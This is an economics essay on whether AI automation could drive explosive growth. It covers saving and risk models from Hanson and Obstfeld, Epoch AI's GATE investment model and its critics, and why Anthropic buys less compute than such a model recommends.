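Here s is the share of income that people invest, after depreciation, and T is the total return on the worst project they fund. Total return counts gains and losses to everyone, and the investor receives i times that amount. The value of i is below 1 if others benefit overall, as when rivals copy a company's better engine, and above 1 if the project harms others more than it helps them. Population grows at rate n, and consumption per person grows at rate g. Capital includes skills and knowledge as well as machines, so s is much higher than the saving rate in ordinary statistics.

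Hanson expects preferences to stay the same because evolution shaped them. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favor parents who value resources for a child a generation from now half as much as resources for themselves today. That works out to impatience of about 3% a year. He argues on similar grounds that θ should be about 1.

Combining the equations gives the return that technology must offer to draw out a given amount of saving, and the growth that follows:

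T = (ρ − θn) / (i − θs)

g = (ρs − in) / (i − θs)

(When θ is 1, the essay's formula for g gives the growth of total consumption rather than consumption per person.) Hanson assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that investors keep half of the total return. With population growing at its 1995 rate of 1.4% a year, the model gives the following values.

| Share of income invested | Total return on the worst project | Return to the investor | Growth per person |
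|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 48% | 80% | 40% | 37% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

The table shows two modes. In the slow mode, investors respond to better projects mainly by saving more, and the return hardly changes. Hanson estimates that saving rose from 7% of income in 1750 to 34% in 1995, while the return to investors rose only from 3% to 5%. In the fast mode, saving is already close to its limit, here 50%, so better technology raises the return instead, and growth rises with it.

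The fast mode depends on the return on the worst project anyone still funds, so a few spectacular inventions are not enough to start it. Most investors have no lasting right to a good project, so they race to be first, and start so early or spend so much that the extra profit disappears. A technology can raise the return on the worst funded project only if it improves nearly all kinds of capital, and bottlenecks make this hard. Free electricity, for example, would have only a minor effect at first because most of what consumers pay covers delivery.

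In the model, very fast growth therefore requires three things. The investor's share i must be smaller than θ, since people would otherwise have to save more than their whole income. The saving rate must come very close to i/θ. At that level of saving, even the worst project must have a return far above people's impatience. Hanson thought no single technology was likely to achieve this quickly. Extrapolating from the past rise in saving, he estimated that the fast mode would arrive around 2150.

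That date rests on only three data points plus a very crude one for 1750, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in a comment on the essay, and Hanson did not dispute this. Hanson later expected much faster growth. In *The Economics of the Singularity*, which Econlib (2008) quotes, he compares past accelerations and finds that another like them would speed up growth by 60 to 250 times. He wrote that the economy would then double in a week to a month, although dividing his present doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. This forecast extends a historical pattern and doesn't follow from the saving model.

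Full automation would meet the condition that Hanson considered hardest. Nearly every investment would become more productive, and the worst project would return almost as much as the average one. The investor's share of the return is less certain. Suppose the total return is 50%, impatience is 3%, θ is 1 and population is constant. The economy then grows by 47% a year if investors keep all of the return, but by only 22% if they keep half. Taxes, theft and free copying can therefore slow growth about as much as doubling θ does.

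### Risk aversion and saving over time

Hanson calls θ "risk aversion", although his model contains no uncertainty. Its investors know what every project will pay, so θ governs only how they spread consumption over time. Many economic models use one number for both this preference and risk aversion because it simplifies the mathematics, but the two preferences are different.

Someone could happily choose an income of $50,000 this year and $100,000 next year over $75,000 in both years, but still refuse to give up a certain $75,000 for a coin toss that pays either $50,000 or $100,000. Risk aversion concerns only the coin toss. A person with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a certain $70,700 in place of the toss, and a person with a risk aversion of 4 would accept $60,600.

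Bostrom asked whether people save more than they did in 1750 because saving has become safer. In 1750, a monarch might have seized an investor's money, or the investor might have died of plague. Hanson agreed that this made sense and said he had left it out. He added that investors seem to act as if severe downturns were much more likely than the recent record suggests.

### Obstfeld's safe and risky capital

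A model has to treat the two preferences separately to show how risk affects growth. The economist Maurice Obstfeld built one that the *American Economic Review* published in 1994. The 1993 working paper, *Risk-Taking, Global Diversification, and Growth*, lets people hold safe capital, which has a low but certain return, and risky capital, which has a higher expected return that varies from year to year. He argues that growth depends on ever more specialized goods, which are risky to invest in because they have few other uses.

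Volatility measures how much the return on risky capital varies. It is the standard deviation of the yearly return, so in about two years out of three the return falls within one volatility of its average. The excess return is the expected return on risky capital minus the return on safe capital. People put this share of their wealth into risky capital:

risky share = excess return / (risk aversion × volatility²)

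The expected growth rate also depends on ψ, the willingness to shift consumption over time, which is 1/θ:

growth = ψ × (safe return − impatience) + (1 + ψ) × excess return² / (2 × risk aversion × volatility²)

Suppose safe capital returns 2%, risky capital returns 12% with a volatility of 20%, impatience is 2% and ψ is 1. With a risk aversion of 5, people hold half their wealth in risky capital and earn 7% on average. They consume 2% of their wealth each year, so the economy grows by 5%. With a risk aversion of 10, the risky share falls to a quarter, the average return to 4.5% and growth to 2.5%. People still consume 2% of their wealth, so growth halves only because they hold more of it in safe capital.

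High returns weaken this effect. If risky capital returns 50%, the excess return is 48%, and people with a risk aversion of 3 will put all their wealth into it unless its volatility exceeds 40%. Broad stock indexes usually have a volatility of 15% to 20%, though shares in a single technology company can exceed 40%. The next table shows growth at higher volatilities and for more cautious investors.

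| Volatility | Risk aversion 3 | Risk aversion 5 | Risk aversion 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% (all) | 48% (all) | 48% (all) |
| 40% | 48% (all) | 29% (60%) | 14% (30%) |
| 60% | 21% (44%) | 13% (27%) | 6% (13%) |
| 80% | 12% (25%) | 7% (15%) | 4% (8%) |

*Expected growth, with the share of wealth in risky capital in brackets. Risky capital returns 50%, safe capital returns 2%, impatience is 2% and ψ is 1.*

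Risk aversion can prevent explosive growth, but it would hold growth near 3% only if people were very risk-averse and the whole stock of automated capital were several times as volatile as the stock market.

When people hold only risky capital, more risk doesn't necessarily reduce growth. They have nowhere safer to put their money, so they can respond only by changing how much they save. If ψ is below 1, they save more as a precaution. With a 50% return, a risk aversion of 3 and ψ at 0.5, growth rises from 24% without risk to 36% at 40% volatility. If ψ is above 1, risk reduces saving and growth. If ψ is 1, risk has no effect on either, which is why the all-risky entries in the table are the same.

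The formula for the risky share assumes that returns vary in many small steps, so investors can always adjust before losing much. That might not hold for AI, because a technology can fail suddenly. Suppose automated capital has an expected return of 50% and a 1% chance each year of losing all its value. Its volatility is only about 15%, so under the formula, people with a risk aversion of 3 should put everything into it. But if they choose once a year and can't sell before the loss, the best share is about 64%. With a 10% chance of total loss and the same expected return, it's about 33%. They would still earn average returns on their wealth of roughly 33% in the first case and 18% in the second, so growth could be very fast, but even a small chance of total loss keeps a good deal of money out of automated capital.

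In Obstfeld's model, people can also turn safe capital into risky capital instantly and at no cost. But much AI spending is irreversible. A company can't sell a data center for what it cost to build, so it has a reason to wait for more information before investing. The model doesn't include this incentive to wait.

### Can investors spread the risk?

Investors care about the volatility of their whole portfolio. In one of Obstfeld's examples, two countries each have risky capital that returns 5% with a volatility of 10%, and safe capital that returns 2%. When people can invest only at home, they put 75% of their wealth into risky capital, and consumption grows by 1.69% a year. If they can also invest in the other country, and the two countries' risky returns are unrelated, splitting their risky investments equally between the countries halves the variance. People then hold only risky capital,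 and consumption growth rises to 2% a year.

The gain can also vanish. In his other example, volatility is only 2%, so people put all their wealth in risky capital from the start. Sharing the risk makes them slightly less cautious about the future, so they save a little less and growth falls from 1.54% to 1.52%.

Using consumption data for eight world regions from 1960 to 1987, Obstfeld calculates that full financial integration could raise growth in every region to 4.4% a year, up from at most 3.6%. He warns against taking this as a literal prediction, partly because he had to assume a risk aversion of 18 to get close to the observed equity premium. Luo, Nie and Young (2019) rework his model for investors who doubt their own model of the economy, and find that integration can lower growth in some developing countries.

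How much investors can spread the risk of AI depends on why projects fail. If data centers fail for unrelated reasons, such as a bad site or a poor manager, owning ten that each have a volatility of 60% reduces the portfolio's volatility to 19%. But many AI investments share a few large uncertainties, such as whether the technology keeps improving and whether customers will pay for it. If the returns on any two projects have a correlation of 0.5, the portfolio's volatility stays above 42%, however many projects it contains. That's more than the 40% at which people with a risk aversion of 3 start to hold back.

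Risk is also harder to spread when projects need a lot of money before they can produce anything. Acemoglu and Zilibotti (1997), in *Was Prometheus Unbound by Chance?*, use this to explain why poor economies grew slowly and erratically for so long. A poor economy can afford only a few large projects, so its people can't spread their risks. They keep much of their wealth in safe, unproductive uses, and their few big investments cause large swings in growth. If some of those investments happen to do well, the economy can afford more kinds of projects, which makes risk-taking safer and growth faster and steadier.

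In their model, markets fund too few risky projects even when everyone behaves sensibly. An investor who opens a new industry gives everyone else another way to spread risk but isn't paid for it. This is one argument for institutions that pool money across many projects, or for public funding of new industries.

The world economy is rich enough to pay for many chip factories and data centers at once, so project size limits investment less today than it did in a poor country before industrialization. Size could still matter for a single company or a small country, which may be able to afford only one such project. Pooling investments across projects doesn't reduce the risk that AI as a whole falls short of expectations.

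### Would bolder and more patient investors take over?

So far, everyone in these models has had the same preferences. But some people are more patient or more willing to take risks than others, and if their wealth grows faster, they will eventually own most of the capital. The preferences of the average person today might then be a poor guide to long-run growth.

*Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, studies which investors end up richest when all of them save the same fraction of their wealth. These are the investors whose wealth has the highest typical growth rate, which accounts for how losses compound. For example, a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves an investor 25% poorer. The best strategy is to invest as someone with a risk aversion of 1 would, which is also called the Kelly rule. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*,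 quotes later work which finds that, at the prices this rule produces, the wealth of an investor who follows it grows faster than that of small rivals using any other strategy.

Taking more risk than the Kelly rule recommends typically doesn't help. If risky capital returns 50% with a volatility of 60% and safe capital returns 2%, the rule is to borrow a third of one's wealth and hold risky capital worth 133% of it. An investor who borrowed enough to hold twice that much risky capital would typically do no better than one who held only safe capital, and an investor who borrowed even more would typically do worse.

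High returns make this selection much faster. With the same numbers, suppose cautious investors with a risk aversion of 10 hold 13% of their wealth in risky capital, while bold investors hold 100%. If both consume 2% of their wealth a year, the typical growth rate of wealth is 30% a year for the bold investors and 6% for the cautious ones. Bold investors who start with a tenth of all wealth would typically own half of it after about nine years. The same shift would take around 40 years if risky capital returned 12% with a volatility of 20%.

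Patience and a weak preference for steady consumption have a similar effect. At a risk-free return of 50%, the wealth of people with a θ of 1 grows by 48% a year, and that of people with a θ of 2 grows by 24%. If the first group starts with 1% of the capital, it owns half after about 19 years. By then the whole economy is growing by 36% a year, up from 24%.

The case that boldness helps investors survive is weaker than the case that patience does. When investors can choose how much to save, a cautious investor can make up for lower returns by consuming less. In some later models, equally patient investors with accurate beliefs all survive, whatever their attitude to risk. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) find in *Market Selection* that markets eliminate investors who make worse forecasts if either the economy's resources or risk aversion stays within some limit, but that the result doesn't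 extend much further. Outside those cases, survival depends on how large an investor's errors are relative to their risk aversion. Some of the people who gain the most in a fast-growing economy could therefore be overconfident about AI rather than well informed, at least for a while.

Competition could also affect how much countries and companies reinvest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines two countries of equal size whose automated economies could each grow at a rate of 0.80. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. By the same arithmetic, it produces more than seven times as much after five years. Binder concludes that countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to stay competitive, and he considers 50% a conservative assumption. He estimates that output would double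 every 20 months if half of it were reinvested.

This is a good reason to doubt that caution could keep the whole world growing slowly, since one large country willing to reinvest would be enough to prevent that. It's a weaker guide to how much the typical country would save. A country that fears its neighbor has a reason to match the neighbor's industrial growth, but one with reliable allies or nuclear weapons might feel safe enough to fall behind. Companies have less freedom than the example suggests, because their shareholders can demand dividends and their governments can tax them.

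Selection among individuals also works only if they keep what they earn. If bold investors' share of wealth rose from a tenth to a half in nine years, most voters' share would fall, and they might well vote to tax the investors' gains. Heirs may also be less bold or patient than the people who made the money.

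## How much AI investment would a growth model recommend?

The Ramsey rule describes saving in an economy that machines already run, but investors today have to decide how much to spend before AI can do most work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, builds that decision into a growth model of the world economy. A single planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on better chips and software. The planner maximizes the lifetime well-being of a typical household, with impatience of 5% a year and a θ of 1.45. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing full automation will take.

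### From investment to output

Spending on chips adds to the stock of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Hardware research gives new chips more computing power per dollar, while software research gets more out of every chip, including old ones. Compute depreciates by 30% a year, compared with 6.5% for ordinary capital.

More compute lets the planner train more capable AI. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI assumes that AI can do 10% of all tasks at first, and that this share starts to rise once training compute passes a threshold. Each further tenfold increase adds about another 15% of tasks, until AI can do everything. Full automation takes about 3 × 10^36 operations of training, about 60 billion times as many as the largest training run at the start of 2025. Better software counts toward this total, and running a model for longer on each problem can make up for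 a shortfall of about 300-fold. The 3 × 10^36 estimate comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and is very uncertain. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible.

The compute that doesn't go into training runs digital workers, who do the automated tasks alongside people. With the default values and some letters changed, output is

Y = Z × E^0.65 × K^0.35

E = (average of n^−0.65 over all tasks)^(−1/0.65)

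Here Z is the level of technology, which the model holds constant, K is ordinary capital, and E is effective labor. Each task has n workers, human and digital. The negative exponent gives the most weight to the tasks with the fewest workers, so tasks that only people can do limit what the other tasks contribute. The elasticity of substitution is 0.61, about twice the value Jones and Tonetti use, so this limit is weaker than in their model. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, which the model omits by default.

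Suppose AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%, digital workers are plentiful, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks. Effective labor then rises by 89% and output by 51%, even without more ordinary capital.

### The cost of expanding quickly

GATE includes adjustment costs for both ordinary capital and compute. Let x be the capital installed in a year as a share of the existing stock. The amount the planner must spend for each dollar of capital installed is

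- Ordinary capital: 1 + x/2
- Compute: ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

| Capital installed in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per dollar of ordinary capital | Cost per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10 |
| 200% | $2.00 | $39 |

*Calculated from GATE's formulas and default values.*

The cost for ordinary capital has some support from British data for 1970 to 2000. (The documentation says that spending as much as the whole stock is worth in one year would waste about 70% of the money, but the formula gives 27%.) The cost for compute is mostly a guess. The 2 in the formula is a two-year timescale, which Epoch AI based on 635 chip factories that took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. The fourth power reflects a judgment that the chip supply chain is much harder to expand than ordinary industry. In a review that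 Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub asked for a better explanation of the adjustment costs. One concern is that compute loses 30% a year, and the table shows that replacing the worn-out chips costs $2.31 per dollar of chips, which seems a lot for a routine purchase.

These costs slow the expansion, but they also give the planner a reason to start early. Suppose the world has $1 trillion of compute and the planner wants to double it. Ignoring depreciation, doubling it in one year costs $10 trillion, while two equal steps over two years cost $3.1 trillion. A planner who expects to need a lot of compute later therefore does better to start buying well before the chips are useful.

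The fourth power also means that doubling the budget for chips buys only about 19% more of them when the stock is already growing several-fold a year. So a large cut in investment may reduce growth only a little.

GATE includes adjustment costs but no delays, so a planner willing to pay enough can have the new compute within the year. In Binder's model, by contrast, spending more does not shorten the time it takes to build a factory. The absence of delays probably makes GATE's early investment and growth too high.

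### What the planner does

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, report that the planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, and that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027. They call this growth figure "extremely unlikely" and recommend the model for studying how the pieces interact, not for precise predictions. In an earlier result, which Epoch AI had already described as unrealistic, the planner immediately put 20% of world output into AI.

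Recommended investment is this high because digital labor would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho point out that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. In GATE's production function, adding a digital workforce as large as the human one would raise output by 57%, or about $60 trillion a year, with ordinary capital unchanged. If that gain were ten years away, getting it a year sooner would be worth about $38 trillion today, discounting by 5% a year for impatience, or about $14 trillion if consumption had doubled by then, since richer people gain less from extra output. Spending trillions to speed up automation is therefore reasonable if the planner is right about what the money will achieve.

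Investing 24% of output in AI would still be a huge change in how the world uses its savings. By Epoch AI's figures, the world saves about 27% of output, and nearly all of that now goes into replacing worn-out capital. If 24% of output went to AI and people didn't consume less, the stock of ordinary capital would shrink by almost 6% a year.

Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and becomes explosive when it can do roughly 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho had expected weak links to hold growth back for longer. The production function helps explain the result, because at 30% automation, 20% growth requires AI to take over only about another 7% of all tasks each year, if digital workers are plentiful and ordinary capital stays fixed. Under the assumed link between training and tasks, that means tripling training compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has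 recently grown slightly faster than that, increasing tenfold every two years.

Once training has passed the threshold, growth can reach 20% without progress speeding up, but only if each tenfold increase in training automates 15% of the world's work, including physical work. There is little evidence for the 15% figure, and Epoch AI lists the assumptions linking compute to automation among those that matter most.

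### Three additions that slow growth

Potlogea and Ho then added three optional features to make the results more realistic.

The first adjustment accounts for research whose benefits go partly to competitors and customers. The planner acts as if research on chips and software were much less productive than it is, so it spends less on that research. On its own, this barely changes investment in 2025. One likely reason is that the adjustment applies only to research and doesn't change the return on buying chips. In Hanson's model, by contrast, investors keep only part of the return on every kind of investment. A company that buys chips to run AI also keeps only part of the return if competition forces it to pass most of the savings on to customers.

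The second addition is uncertainty about how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's model, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do all of them. Together, the two additions cut initial AI investment from 24% to about 15% of world output.

This risk is mild. Even in the bad case, AI triples the share of tasks it can do, which could raise output by as much as half, so there is no outcome in which most of the money is wasted. The bad case also never happens in the simulation, because AI always achieves full automation. Once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, the planner knows that full automation will follow.

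GATE also uses a single parameter for both risk aversion and the preference for steady consumption over time, which Obstfeld's model sets separately. Users therefore can't make GATE's investors more cautious about risk without also making them less willing to postpone consumption.

The third addition prevents people from changing tasks. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it stop contributing instead of moving to the remaining tasks. The gain in output from automating 30% of tasks instead of 10% then falls from 51% to 29%. Reality lies between this assumption and the default, in which everyone moves at once.

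With all three additions, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The additions therefore slow growth considerably but don't keep it near its historical rate of 3%. This result supports expectations of fast growth less than it seems to, for two reasons. The planner has already stopped worrying about failure by the time AI can do 40% of tasks, and the result gives growth at a level of automation, not at a date. If some obstacle delayed that level of automation by 20 years, the 12% figure might not change.

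### Why is actual investment so much lower?

The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. GATE's planner would have spent about 65 times as much, or about 40 times as much with the first two additions.

The cost formula gives a rough idea of how differently investors and the planner must value chips. The planner keeps buying until the last chip costs as much as it is worth. If all the AI money went into chips, the planner would cut its spending from $25 trillion to $380 billion only if it valued each chip at about a twentieth as much. The difference in value is smaller than the difference in spending because chips are much cheaper when the stock grows slowly.

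No single reason has to account for the whole gap, because moderate doubts can combine into a very large one. As an illustration, suppose a company expects to keep a fifth of the value its chips create, sees a 50% chance that they will turn out worthless, and expects taxes to take half of what remains. It would value each chip at a twentieth of the planner's figure.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several such doubts. Investors may expect regulation to slow the use of AI, or governments to tax unusually high profits. They may be unsure how much it will cost to automate physical work. They may also dislike risks whose odds they can't estimate, or follow what others do. GATE includes none of these. Golub thought that taxes and subsidies would be easy to add and could greatly change when automation happens.

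The model also leaves out practical obstacles, apart from construction delays. Epoch AI notes that GATE's digital workers can do physical jobs without robots. If the planner also had to build robots, each chip would produce less until there were enough robots. That would reduce the value of buying chips early and could explain much of the gap in 2025.

Finally, the model may be wrong about what compute can do. Potlogea and Ho accept that investors may see problems the model misses, and say they can't identify the main cause of the gap. They still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI development could do. That evidence seems weak, because a model that leaves out construction delays, robots and the chance of serious loss would recommend too much early investment even if current spending were about right.

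### Criticism from both sides

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) both put the odds of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading the technical paper didn't change their minds. Benzell reasoned that without new physical equipment, AI could take over at most about a quarter of work, roughly the share that people can do remotely. Such growth would require AI to do nearly all of that work by 2027, and there wouldn't be time to build the machines for the rest.

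He also tried the most pessimistic estimate of the computing needed for full automation that the model's website allowed. The model's world economy still grew by 10% in 2030. He argued that a model that produces a boom under every permitted setting can't help anyone judge whether a boom will happen. This is a serious objection to Potlogea and Ho's claim that their results are robust, because varying the inputs can't test assumptions that all the runs share. One of these is that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Users can limit how many tasks AI can do, but Epoch AI finds that growth before AI reaches the limit changes little as long as the limit is high enough.

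Benzell's other main complaint is about saving. As machines replace workers, income moves from people who earn wages to people who own capital, and the two groups may save very different shares of their income. Government deficits also affect how much is left to invest. He would prefer to let users set the saving rate themselves, as in the simple accumulation rule, instead of deriving it from the preferences of one hypothetical household.

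Golub was more positive and recommended publication, but he doubted that one fixed number could describe how human and AI work fit together. An AI system that assists experienced staff today may later supervise or replace them, which would change which tasks are the weak links. He also questioned whether companies necessarily do too little AI research, since they ignore harms such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons as well as some of the benefits to others.

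Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE was far too conservative. In his view, the model effectively leaves out AI that works faster or better than people, and therefore how such AI could speed up research and the construction of chip factories. The website's scenario for unusually fast progress was much slower than his own middle estimate. GATE also assumes that AI improves only computing technology, so automating the economy never leads to better batteries or cheaper ways to make steel.

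Potlogea and Ho mention criticism from both sides as one reason to take GATE seriously, but the model's errors don't necessarily cancel, because they matter most at different times. Leaving out robots and construction delays makes growth too fast in the first few years, while leaving out inventions probably makes later growth too slow. GATE could therefore be roughly right that automation leads to much faster growth but badly wrong about investment in 2025.

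### One planner instead of many companies

Golub notes that if markets are sufficiently complete, a competitive market leads to the same choices a planner would make, apart from the spillovers of research. Among other things, companies would have to be able to insure against AI arriving late, and no such insurance exists on anything near the scale of these investments.

If automation comes three years later than expected, GATE's planner has some idle chips and a few years of lower consumption, then collects the full benefit. A company that borrowed to buy the same chips could go bankrupt while it waited, even though it was right about the technology. Its creditors or competitors might then get the chips cheaply and earn the profits. The planner owns everything and has no creditors, so its investment decision depends only on the return to the world as a whole.

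Competition can also push spending up. AI companies may invest just to take customers from one another, which has no value to a planner. Benzell points out that competing companies also repeat one another's training runs, which a planner would never do. He would divide GATE's training compute by five to allow for five leading developers, though he thinks this might delay automation by only about a year. With training compute growing tenfold every two years, the delay would be about 17 months.

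## Why do AI companies that expect rapid progress not buy more compute?

Some AI company leaders expect progress almost as fast as GATE's planner does, yet they buy far less compute than the planner would. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would probably arrive within one to three years. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it, and asked why Anthropic was spending less than some of its rivals.

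### Amodei's argument

Amodei answered that a company has to order compute one to two years before it can use it. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by December and $1 trillion a year later. To prepare, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year commitment. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if growth arrived a year late, which would put revenue at $100 billion at the end of 2027, or slowed to fivefold a year, which would put it at $250 billion.

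He was more certain about the technology than about the revenue. He saw a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years and about a 50% chance within one to three. But he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two after that, or conceivably five, because customers need time to adopt new tools.

The $800 billion figure overstates the danger because it assumes that Anthropic would spend as much on compute as it hoped to earn. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or about $2 of revenue per dollar of compute. At that ratio, Anthropic would need $500 billion of compute to support $1 trillion of revenue. Sales of $800 billion would easily cover that cost, but sales of $100 billion or $250 billion would not. The argument therefore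 holds if the forecast is off by a year, but not if revenue falls 20% short.

Patel objected that even if the technology took the full three years, Amodei should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, and Anthropic didn't seem to be building toward that. Amodei replied with figures for the whole industry. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute (measured by the power it draws) in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would mean about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He expected AI revenue to reach the trillions before 2030. He also said that compute couldn't keep tripling forever, because he expected AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10% to 20% a year, not 300%.

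### An example with three contracts

Suppose a company can sign one of three contracts, for $50 billion, $150 billion or $500 billion of compute. Each dollar of compute that customers use earns two dollars of revenue, and unused compute earns nothing. Demand, meaning the revenue the company could earn with unlimited compute, will turn out to be $100 billion, $300 billion or $1,000 billion.

| Compute bought | Profit if demand is 100 (30% chance) | Profit if demand is 300 (40%) | Profit if demand is 1,000 (30%) | Average profit |
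|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | −50 | 150 | 150 | 90 |
| 500 | −400 | −200 | 500 | −50 |

*Billions of dollars. Invented figures.*

Even without risk aversion, a company that maximizes average profit buys 150, despite a 30% chance that it could have used 500. Each dollar it spends beyond 150 has a 30% chance of earning two dollars, so it brings back only 60 cents on average. At two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, buying for the best case raises average profit only if that case is more likely than not.

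By this test, Amodei's forecasts don't justify a trillion-dollar order. If the technology has about an even chance of arriving within three years, and revenue may lag by a year or more, then the chance of $1 trillion of revenue by the end of 2027 is well under half. He can expect extraordinary progress and still sensibly decline to place that order, because the right size for it depends on revenue in one particular year.

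The risk of bankruptcy is a separate reason for caution. A company that could not survive a loss of 50 would choose the smallest contract and give up 40 of average profit. (If it could buy any amount, it could buy almost 150 before the possible loss reached 50.) Even owners who aren't risk-averse could prefer the smallest contract. The middle one carries a 30% chance of ending the company, so the smallest is better if the company's later profits are worth more than about $133 billion. For comparison, investors had recently valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

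But bankruptcy can also encourage gambling, because it limits what shareholders can lose. Suppose shareholders have $40 billion at stake and suppliers or lenders bear any loss beyond that. Ignoring later profits, the shareholders would gain an average of $122 billion from the largest contract, $93 billion from the middle one and $50 billion from the smallest. Suppliers who see this will ask for guarantees or money up front. Whether the threat of bankruptcy reduces investment therefore depends on who would bear the loss and how much the company's future is worth to its owners.

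The example undervalues unused compute by treating it as worthless. Amodei points out that an AI company with too few customers can use the spare capacity to train better models. If unused compute were worth more than about 57 cents on the dollar for research, the largest contract would have the highest average profit. But research doesn't bring in cash right away. With demand of 100, the company would still owe 500, so the research would help it only if someone kept it in business until it could sell the results.

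### Irreversible investment and the value of waiting

The company in the example could also buy some compute now and the rest later. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, develops the general theory of irreversible investments that can wait. Investing today gives up the chance to learn more first, so the expected profit has to cover the value of that chance as well as the cost of the project.

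The company should buy the first 50 of compute at once because it will use all of it whatever happens. Buying the next 100 now would earn 40 on average, but waiting until it knows demand would earn 70. If it waits, it can buy the extra compute only when customers want it, which gives it a 70% chance of making 100 and no chance of a loss. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, even to a company that doesn't mind risk. If the company could resell unused compute for what it paid, buying now would also earn 70 on average, and it would have no reason to wait.

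Waiting is also risky, because customers may go elsewhere and suppliers may sell out. In the example, the company should wait only if buying late brings more than 57% of the profit it would have made by buying early with the same knowledge.

Real compute contracts vary in how irreversible they are. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion of signed compute contracts for Anthropic, and classes $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and $218 billion as partly cancelable. Under its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, Anthropic must make minimum payments whether or not it uses the compute, and its main way out is a serious breach by the supplier.

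At the other extreme, Anthropic's contract with Elon Musk's SpaceX runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The exit clause limits Anthropic's loss if demand falls. It also lets SpaceX take the compute back, and SpaceX is most likely to want to do so when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most.

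Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can leave with little or no notice. (An S-1 is a document companies file before selling shares to the public.) At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

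### The fear of losing the race

When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would be much better than $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also argued that research has diminishing returns, so a company that already spends $50 billion a year on it may do better to spend the next $20 billion on serving customers.

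A company that turns customers away loses their future business as well as this year's sales if they never come back. In the example, a company that buys 150 turns away 700 of revenue when demand is 1,000. Buying 500 is better if each dollar of revenue turned away costs the company more than about 67 cents in later profit. That is a large loss but not an absurd one for a customer who would have stayed for several years. A company that expects the leader to take most of the market should therefore buy much more than one that expects to share it. Amodei expects three or four companies to share it, as in cloud computing, which makes falling behind for a year less costly.

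If every company bought cautiously, compute would arrive later, but it wouldn't necessarily grow more slowly. A company that buys 150 instead of 500, and then triples its compute every year, reaches 500 about 13 months later. If it always ordered for the middle case, it would stay about a year behind a company that ordered for the best case, but both would grow at the same rate. Caution would lower the growth rate only if companies became more cautious as their orders got larger. This is possible, because a mistake on a trillion-dollar order is harder to survive.

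### Anthropic bought too little for early 2026

Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the company's figure for May as $47 billion. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, Amodei said that Anthropic had "difficulties with compute" because it had planned for growth of up to tenfold a year but grew at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter. Despite the article's title, 80-fold is an annual rate, which means that revenue tripled in the quarter.

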